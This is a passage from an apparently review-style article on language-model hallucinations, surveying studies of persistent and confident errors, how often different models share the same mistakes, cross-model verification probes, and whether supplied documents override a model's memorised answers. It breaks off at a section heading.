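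An error counts as certain if its score is above the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Some errors would exceed such a threshold even if they were no different from the rest, as with the delusions that Xu and colleagues counted. Better evidence that these errors are different is that they stay certain under a different prompt more often than chance would predict. Of the Natural Questions errors that were certain under at least one of two prompts, 13 to 41% on average were certain under both, compared with 4 to 14% for random selections of errors.

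Probes detected these errors well. Methods that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst, and methods that measured certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general. A linear probe did only slightly worse on confident errors, and training it on more of these errors raised its score by another 1 to 5%. In cases where the right answer is easy to reach, this supports the view that a model's internal signals reveal its errors.

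But it has little bearing on most of the errors in Tan and colleagues' study. A model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times to a plainly worded question will almost certainly fail a test that requires six correct answers to that question. *HACK* would therefore classify nearly all self-consistent errors as made without knowledge, and steering corrected few errors of that kind. In the earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues leave for future work the errors in which the model is certain of a wrong answer and does not know the right one.

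The two views differ most on these errors. Tan and colleagues' probe scores of 0.75 to 0.86 may come from cases where the model has stored the right answer but has trouble retrieving it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty can't deal with errors that persist across prompts, and that these may require better training data or fact-checking against outside sources.

### Errors that survive rewording

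To look for hidden right answers, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and tried rewordings, different instructions and five sampling settings. They call an error recoverable if any attempt produces the right answer, and persistent if none does and the model never expresses doubt.

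Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean persistent errors, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' meaning, arbitrary errors. A persistent error also doesn't have to repeat the same wrong answer, because a model that names a different wrong city each time still fails every attempt.

With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent, and the model expressed doubt about the remaining 2%. The recoverable share probably includes some lucky guesses, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time. The model answered the typical recoverable question correctly on only 13 to 17% of 30 rewordings.

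Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. So on most questions that the models had always got wrong, they expressed doubt at least once when given the option. The remaining 4% are the closest match to memorised false answers with no accessible correct answer, because the models kept giving false answers even when invited to decline.

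Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34% of the original persistent errors, but 50% of those that remained after the invitation. They missed about 36% of recoverable errors in both cases. Results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for the remaining persistent errors.

Methods that read internal activations flagged a larger share of persistent errors than of recoverable ones, while methods that relied on the model's stated confidence did worst on persistent errors. This suggests that the activations contain information that the output doesn't. However, Kim and colleagues measured the share of errors that these methods flagged but not the share of correct answers, and a detector that flagged every answer would catch every persistent error.

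### Agreement in stronger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested larger commercial models on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Fifty-three people on a university course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Ding also ran a smaller check on 48 questions, collecting ten answers to each from Anthropic's Claude models.

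The last column of the table, derived from the others, shows the share of a model's errors in which at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Most common answer wrong | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors with such agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 71% |
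| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 88% | 36% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% for all its answers, so agreement was almost useless as a sign that an answer was right. Agreement was somewhat informative for the smaller mini model. In a separate comparison, asking mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

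Many of the errors recurred when different people ran the test with their own prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every person who tested them, though on average only two or three people tested each question. Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Agreement on GPQA can have causes other than memorisation. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content on only 56% of them, and the model chose option D much less than a quarter of the time in any order. Some of the agreement therefore came from a preference for certain positions. GPQA also requires reasoning, so a model may repeat a mistaken calculation as well as a mistaken fact.

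The Claude results have wide margins of error because they rest on 48 questions, and newer models have replaced all four in the table. They still show the limits of an ordinary error rate. A closed-book benchmark such as SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which gives an error rate and an abstention rate. With one answer per question, neither rate measures how many of the errors the model would repeat. Asking each question ten times would distinguish a model that guesses from one that has memorised falsehoods, even if both answer 30% of questions wrongly.

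### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, a model can also become consistent about something it has never memorised, because each token depends on the text before it, including any false claims. Suppose a model guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland and then names her school. Every new sample of the school sentence follows the claim about Portland, so the samples may agree on a Portland school. Someone who checks only that sentence will see little sign that the birthplace was a guess.

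In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often unsupported claims followed one another in long factual answers by Qwen3 models, using another model with web search to check each claim. In the version with 8 billion weights, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about half of those that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest version, with 0.6 billion weights, the ratio was only 1.08, mainly because most of its claims were unsupported. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti allowed for hard topics by comparing claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, though a difficult part of an otherwise easy topic could still produce a run of errors.

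Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. In the 8-billion-weight model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17 nats. Across four models, there were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones. These figures compare errors only with other errors. True claims late in an answer may also have low entropy, so the drop doesn't show how much worse a detector becomes at telling true claims from unsupported ones.

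Chakrabarti's broader conclusion that bigger models are less reliable needs some care, because on one set of open-ended questions the largest model's rate of unsupported claims rose faster than the smallest model's but stayed lower throughout. The smallest model's rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. The rate for the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%.

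A stronger model could still help detect a false claim after the weaker model's own uncertainty had faded. Once a false claim began, the weaker model's token-level entropy halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti then used the stronger model to lower the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This removed 35 to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, but it relied on information from the stronger model that the weaker model's output did not provide.

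## Whether other models catch what one model misses

Chakrabarti's stronger model still disagreed with false claims that the weaker model no longer showed uncertainty about. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, they will agree on it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The value of checking with a second model therefore depends on how often models share errors, and published figures range from 3% to 87%.

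### The case for an outside model

A model is a poor judge of its own mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, even after allowing for how lenient the model was in general. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own. Hiding the wrong answer and asking the model to answer the question again didn't help much, because the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time.

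A different model may not repeat the error. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This figure comes from one pair of models. Llama was also five times as large, so it probably answered many of the questions correctly.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer but writes nothing itself. One probe turns the verifier's activations into a suspicion score, *s*ᵥ, and another does the same for the first model's activations, giving *s*ₘ. The final score is

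(1 − *λ*) × *s*ₘ + *λ* × *s*ᵥ,

where *λ* is the weight on the verifier, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate validation set. This takes only one pass through the verifier, whereas methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

On repeated errors, the verifier raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained on a different one. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, for example, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with probes trained on the same set and from 0.73 to 0.83 with probes trained on a different set.

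Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers on the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B, for which the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Best *λ* | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small Llama's probe was slightly worse than Qwen's own, but the two together did better than either alone, which shows the benefit of using a different model. With the large verifiers, nearly all of the gain came from the verifier itself. The best *λ* for Qwen2.5-72B was 1, which means the first model's activations were not used. In the main tests, every verifier was larger than the model it checked, so those gains combine the benefit of a different model with that of a better one.

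A vote among different models can also be more accurate than a vote among repeated samples from one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of answers fail on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among four different models, with one answer each, was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a vote among 32 samples from one model.

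Some of that gap came from the strength of the other models. When Liu compared panels with equal average accuracy, the advantage of four different models on these problems fell from 27 percentage points to 12.5. On the 2025 competition and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the advantage almost disappeared.

### What agreement costs

Xu and colleagues tested agreement between models as a way to filter answers on TriviaQA. They kept a model's answer only if enough of the other three models matched it, and they tried minimums of one, two and three. They call this debate, although the models exchanged no arguments, and they did not replace the answers they discarded.

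The first number in each cell of the table is the share of all questions whose answer was correct and passed the filter. The second is the share whose answer was a confident error, as judged by token probability, and passed the filter.

| Model | No filter | One match | Two matches | Three matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 / 7.3 | 58.8 / 4.3 | 47.2 / 2.8 | 31.1 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 / 8.3 | 46.5 / 3.5 | 41.9 / 2.3 | 32.1 / 1.2 |
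| Mistral-7B | 53.6 / 14.6 | 45.9 / 5.0 | 40.6 / 2.5 | 30.0 / 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.2 / 8.3 | 62.2 / 5.8 | 48.9 / 3.7 | 31.9 / 1.7 |

Requiring one match lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points, requiring two lowered it by 13 to 22, and requiring three lowered it by 24 to 39. The strictest filter removed 80 to 91% of confident errors, but it also removed about half of the correct answers. Someone who uses only the answers that pass therefore sees a smaller reduction in the share of confident errors. For Llama, that share fell from 7.4% of all answers to 3.6% of those that passed the strictest filter. For GPT-3.5, requiring one match barely changed the share, from 8.3% to 7.9%.

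Requiring one match removed 30 to 66% of confident errors and 65 to 76% of other errors. Other models are thus more likely to share a model's confident errors than its less confident ones.

The last column is similar for every model because three matches mean that all four models agree, whichever one is being tested. About 8% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

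*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had chosen the same wrong option. On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

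Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a shared-error rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because their errors counted as correct wherever the grading model had made the same ones.

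Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 four-option questions, without internet access. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

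The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it could still help someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. But the models averaged 75% accuracy, and if 15 such models made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors account for much of the difference between that figure and the vote's actual accuracy.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that voting can't recover them. The figure doesn't support this conclusion, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

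Liu's panel of four models from different companies was unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA questions (3%), but it was rarely unanimous. Liu reports that 76.9% of its unanimous answers were right, so almost a quarter counted as wrong. Together, these figures imply that the panel agreed on only 26 questions.

Some of the six were not really errors. Two were correct answers in a format that the automatic marking rejected. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram, and in a fourth they left out details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure. The other two look like real shared mistakes. In the one that comes closest to a memorised false answer, all four models went wrong by making a standard association between an absorption line in the spectrum of a distant source and the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen.

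Liu also derives a formula for how often *M* models will all give the same wrong answer:

*s*ᴹ × ∏ ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), with *j* running from 0 to *M* − 1 and *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. The product is the probability that all *M* models are wrong, and *s*ᴹ is the probability that, if they are, they all give that same wrong answer.

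If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four fail on 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, close to what Liu measured between families, they all fail on 7%. They then agree on the same wrong answer for 0.4% of questions if *s* is 0.5, and for 4.6% if *s* is 0.9. Unanimous errors therefore become common only when models fail on the same questions and most of their wrong answers to a question are the same. Measuring *a*, *ρ* and *s* requires questions with known answers, so the formula can estimate how many unanimous answers are wrong, but not which ones.

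### Why the figures differ so much

These figures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is a share of the questions on which one model was consistently wrong, including those the other model got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If Llama-3.1-70B had answered 80% of Tan and colleagues' questions correctly, the same 9.6% would be almost half of the questions it got wrong, similar to the leaderboard figures. Liu's 3% is a share of all questions, and it requires four models to agree instead of two.

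Wrong answers also coincide by chance more often when there are fewer options. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random choice and 1 is complete agreement, the 60% on HELM becomes 0.40 and the 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard becomes 0.34, so most of the gap between them disappears. Manrique and colleagues don't say how much of their 87% would be expected by chance. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models choosing at random would score 67%, and any question that only one model failed would score 100%.

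Models' errors have more room to differ when the models write their own answers than when they choose from a list. On TriviaQA, which asks for written answers, Xu and colleagues' four models were unanimously wrong on fewer than 3% of questions. This may also explain the low figure on GPQA. Liu describes GPQA as marked by option letter but quotes wrong answers that are written out, which suggests that the models did not choose from a list. On MMLU-Pro, where Liu says that the ten options forced wrong answers to coincide, the panel was unanimously wrong on 14% of questions. Test writers also choose wrong options that sound plausible, so models can choose the same one without having memorised it.

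Stronger models share a larger proportion of their errors, partly because they make fewer careless ones. Faulty questions may exaggerate this trend. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer, and this will count as a shared error. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the ten hardest questions in their set was flawed, and that others depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling probably too recent for the models to have learned.

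Shared training data could explain many of the genuine shared errors. Two models trained on much the same web pages should tend to give the same answers, including false ones, and larger models should be the most alike because they fit that text more closely. None of these studies tests this explanation directly. Xu and colleagues controlled the training data when they fine-tuned a model on false answers, but they did not check whether different models then made the same errors. If shared data is the cause, other models should be most useful for catching errors specific to one model, such as a misapplied association, and least useful for catching falsehoods that are common on the web.

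### Whether to choose a different model or a better one

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to measure how much a second reviewer helps. The reviewers checked versions of 30 Korean pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with a total of 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

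On the 29 pieces where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, scored no higher than a same-model review.

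Outside reviewers can also make false claims because of gaps in their own knowledge. Song classified 187 of the reviewers' 1,995 false alarms as probably having this cause, and most of these claimed that some tool or feature did not exist. The count is rough because the classification relied on keywords and nobody checked it by hand. The results may also not apply to memorised false answers, because the planted errors included missing functions and internal contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing the relevant fact.

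Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two benefits mathematically. Suppose that two models judge a set of false claims, that they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, and that their errors have a correlation *ρ*. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers the share to 6.8%.

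These correlations are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, reading their verdicts both from their output and from probes on their activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared errors were only slightly less common across families (8.9% of false claims) than within them (9.8%). With another type, shared errors were slightly more common across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor guide to whether it will make a useful checker.

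Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector on both models' activations to pick out the false claims among those that both models had accepted. A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than this joint detector. Ordinary probes, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, reached an AUROC of 0.90, which was 0.07 higher than the joint detector's. Like Tan and colleagues' results with large verifiers, this suggests that a checker's accuracy matters more than whether it is a different model.

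### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, and the rate of shared errors must be at least this high.

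Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the consistency floor is 6%, and the other 4 shared errors go undetected. On three sets of real questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but the check could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were.

Comparing models' verdicts on a claim and its negation exposes errors only when models contradict themselves, and models with a firm false belief may not. A model that has memorised Chicago as Obama's birthplace would accept "Obama was born in Chicago" and reject "Obama was not born in Chicago". Two such models would be as consistent as two models that knew the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from verdicts alone how common such errors are, because the verdicts would be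 the same if the other claim in each pair were the true one.

To look for these hidden errors, the researchers ranked the claims that both models had accepted by how close the less certain of two probes was to rejecting each one. The ranking reached an AUROC of 0.77 with one type of probe and 0.71 with the other. In one comparison, 23% of the claims in the most suspect tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both models had accepted. The claims being ranked don't need labels, but the probes need labelled examples for training. The ranking is likely to miss memorised false answers because it rates claims as least suspect when both models seem certain of them.

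## Whether supplied text overrides a memorised answer

A document can supply the right answer even when every available model has learned the same false one. This is one reason developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, called its parametric knowledge. The document corrects a false memorised answer only if the model follows it. The first experiments on knowledge conflicts seemed to give contradictory results, partly because they tested different combinations of right and wrong sources.

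### Four combinations of memory and text

The supplied text and the memorised answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The examples in the table are possible answers to the question "Where was Barack Obama born?"

| Model's memory | Supplied text | Source to follow | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (Honolulu) | Right (Honolulu) | Either | The model misreads the text and drops a correct answer |
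| Right (Honolulu) | Wrong (Chicago) | Memory | The false text displaces a correct memory |
| Wrong (Chicago) | Right (Honolulu) | Text | The model keeps its false answer or takes another wrong answer from the text |
| Wrong (Chicago) | Wrong (Chicago or Kenya) | Neither | The text reinforces the false answer or replaces it with another |

A model that always copied the document would replace its false memorised answers whenever the document was correct, but it would also replace correct answers whenever the document was false. A model that always ignored documents would keep all its memorised answers, including the false ones. An experiment testing whether a model can identify the correct source therefore needs some conflicts in which the memorised answer is right and others in which the document is right.

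### Edited passages and fluent ones

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited real passages to contradict a model's memorised answers. They replaced every mention of the answer with another name, date, number or place of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

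Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older model, on two question sets. The version trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. On familiar questions, this ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. But on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, the standard model's ratio was 1.5%, compared with about 30% on the training questions. Much of this repetition therefore came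 from answers that the model had just learned in fine-tuning.

Training also affected how much the model relied on passages. When Longpre and colleagues trained it with less relevant passages, it ignored passages more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained to read many passages at once had a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

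Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage makes it incoherent. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They asked eight models questions from PopQA, then asked again with a fluent passage, written by ChatGPT, that supported a different answer. The models often kept their answers when the passage had only a swapped name, but readily adopted the answers in the fluent passages. With two passages against the memorised answer and none for it, the models gave the memorised answer in 2% to 16% of the cases where they gave either that answer or the one in the passages. Because the same models read both kinds of text, this is good evidence that the way a document is written affects whether a model accepts it, although the fluent passages also contained more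 supporting detail.

Xie and colleagues also report a strong "confirmation bias" when the prompt includes evidence for both answers. With one passage on each side, the eight models' ratios ranged from 43% to 65% and averaged 54%, close to an even split. With two on each side, the average was 64%, so the models do show a bias, but a smaller one than the phrase suggests.

Their results combine cases where the opposing passage corrects a false answer with cases where it contradicts a true one. ChatGPT had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage gave the true answer, Otto Preminger. ChatGPT had also correctly named Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France, but the opposing passage named Néma, a town in Mauritania. A high rate of following the text is welcome in the first kind of case but harmful in the second.

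### Separating correction from deception

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one. Some documents were correct. In others, the researchers had multiplied a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10, shifted a year, or replaced a name with a similar or absurd one.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested only questions that a model had answered wrongly. They then gave the model an unedited passage containing the right answer. For example, a model that had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 received a passage in which he caught cholera.

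| Study | Memory | Supplied text | Model kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Presumed right | Real passage with the answer swapped | Up to 20% or 75%, depending on training set |
| Xie and colleagues | Right or wrong | Two fluent passages for another answer | 2–16% (memorisation ratio) |
| Wu and colleagues (*ClashEval*) | Right | Altered document | 21–59% |
| Wu and colleagues (*ClashEval*) | Wrong | Correct document | 4–7% |
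| Kortukov and colleagues | Wrong | Real, correct document | 0.1–6.2% |

The early findings conflict much less when cases with a wrong memorised answer are separated from cases with a wrong document. Models seldom kept a wrong answer when a correct document contradicted it, but often kept a right answer when the document was wrong. The studies also judged the same behaviour differently. Longpre and colleagues counted "Germany" as a failure because the model had ignored the passage, whereas *ClashEval* would count it as a success.

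*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that tests with artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models reject supplied text, compared with tests that use documents from real searches. Even a low memorisation ratio is ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that it can include questions whose original answer the model never knew.

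The same ambiguity affects the encouraging figures for correction. Kortukov and colleagues treated any wrong answer given without a document as the model's parametric knowledge, and *ClashEval* did much the same. Many of those answers must have been guesses. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions correctly without a document, since most of them concerned recent events. A model should give up a guess easily. If 10% of a model's wrong answers were memorised, and it kept 40% of those but none of its guesses, it would keep only 4% of its wrong answers. The published rates therefore don't rule out a serious problem with memorised false answers. Neither study repeated its questions to find out which errors were stable.

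In Kortukov and colleagues' cases, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer 1.6% of the time on average, but switched to a different wrong answer 21% of the time. Measuring only how often a model keeps its memorised answer will therefore miss most of these failed corrections.

Kortukov and colleagues found that a document was less likely to correct a model's wrong answer if it also contained that answer, an effect they call parametric bias. This probably matters most for errors that come from misapplied associations, because an accurate document about the subject is likely to mention the associated answer. For example, a biography that says Obama was born in Honolulu will also say a lot about Chicago. Passages with swapped names can't reveal this problem because the swap removes the original answer.

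### Two attempts at a general account in 2026

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that strong but wrong knowledge suppresses the evidence in the prompt, while missing knowledge lets misleading text dominate. The proposal rests on attention maps from example cases. When the memory was wrong, attention spread over general names and gave little weight to the words that settled the question. When the knowledge was missing, attention concentrated on the misleading words. Such maps do not show what determined the answer.

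The diagnosis only partly fits the earlier results. Models kept only 4–7% of their wrong answers in *ClashEval*. They should have kept more if strong wrong memories regularly suppressed evidence, unless nearly all of those answers were guesses. Misleading text can also override what a model already knows. GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 61% of the altered documents, even though it had answered those questions correctly without them.

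A month later, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argued that the earlier studies had set models different tasks. The framework distinguishes three regimes, each with its own deciding factor:

| Regime | What the prompt contains | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Single source | One document and a question | How coherent and assertive the document is |
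| Competition | The model's own answer and a conflicting document | How well the model knows the fact |
| Task selection | An instruction about which source to use | The instruction |

To test this, Jeripity Venkata contradicted five recent models on 450 PopQA questions with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In the competition test, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. The next table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. "Obscure" refers to the third of the questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" to the third whose subjects had the most. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions.

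| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

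The results best supported the prediction about instructions. When instructed to rely only on the document, the models adopted nearly every false answer. When warned that the document might contain errors and instructed to use their own knowledge, three of the models adopted very few. A model can therefore retain a correct memorised answer even when it gives the document's false one.

The prediction about competition held clearly for four models but only weakly for Gemini. For Claude, each tenfold increase in a subject's page views multiplied the odds of adopting the false answer by about 0.41. For example, if Claude followed a false sentence about an obscure film 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1), it would follow one about a film with ten times the page views about 89% of the time. The competition prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the model's earlier answer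 was not the only change.

The prediction about single sources is the weakest part of the framework, because every document in the experiment was the same kind of short, assertive sentence. The claim that coherence decides the outcome rests on earlier work, mainly Xie and colleagues' comparison. Supplied text also overrode Llama's memorised answer less often on famous subjects, even when the prompt contained no earlier answer. The framework did not predict this.

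Jeripity Venkata had expected models to keep their wrong answers more often than their right ones, but found no sign of this. In a version of the competition test where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence 83% of the time if its own answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for correction, but the new answer was false in both cases, so a model that had been wrong only replaced one false answer with another. The wrong answers also included guesses, not just memorised answers.

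### How much depends on the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) used 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights to repeat a study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The original study had implied that models answer from memory rather than from the prompt more often if they are larger or if the country appears more often in their training data.

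The effect of size generally held across the 31 models, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the number of weights and the share of memorised answers. This is partly because small models had memorised fewer facts. Several could not say who wrote any of the books, even without a conflicting text.

The effect of frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models. Pythia-12B gave the memorised capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of those about the most-mentioned tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11% and 9%. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, although word frequency in public text may also differ from that in Qwen's training data.

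These results count against a strict reading of the three regimes. The prompts contained one source and no earlier answer from the model, so the model's familiarity with the country should have had little effect, but in many models the effect was large. One difference between the studies is that Fouilhé and colleagues gave the models raw text to continue, whereas Jeripity Venkata used ordinary chat requests to commercial services.

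The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the false statement appeared in a question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the same statement came before the words "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A result from one template is therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model holds an answer. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

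A model can follow the supplied text without understanding it. The researchers changed the false statement to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, and compared the probabilities of London and Warsaw. The smallest Pythia model still gave a higher probability to the city from the prompt 97% of the time, which suggests that it was just copying a name. For Pythia-12B, adding "not" reduced that figure from 51% to 9%.

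### Attention heads that promote memory or context

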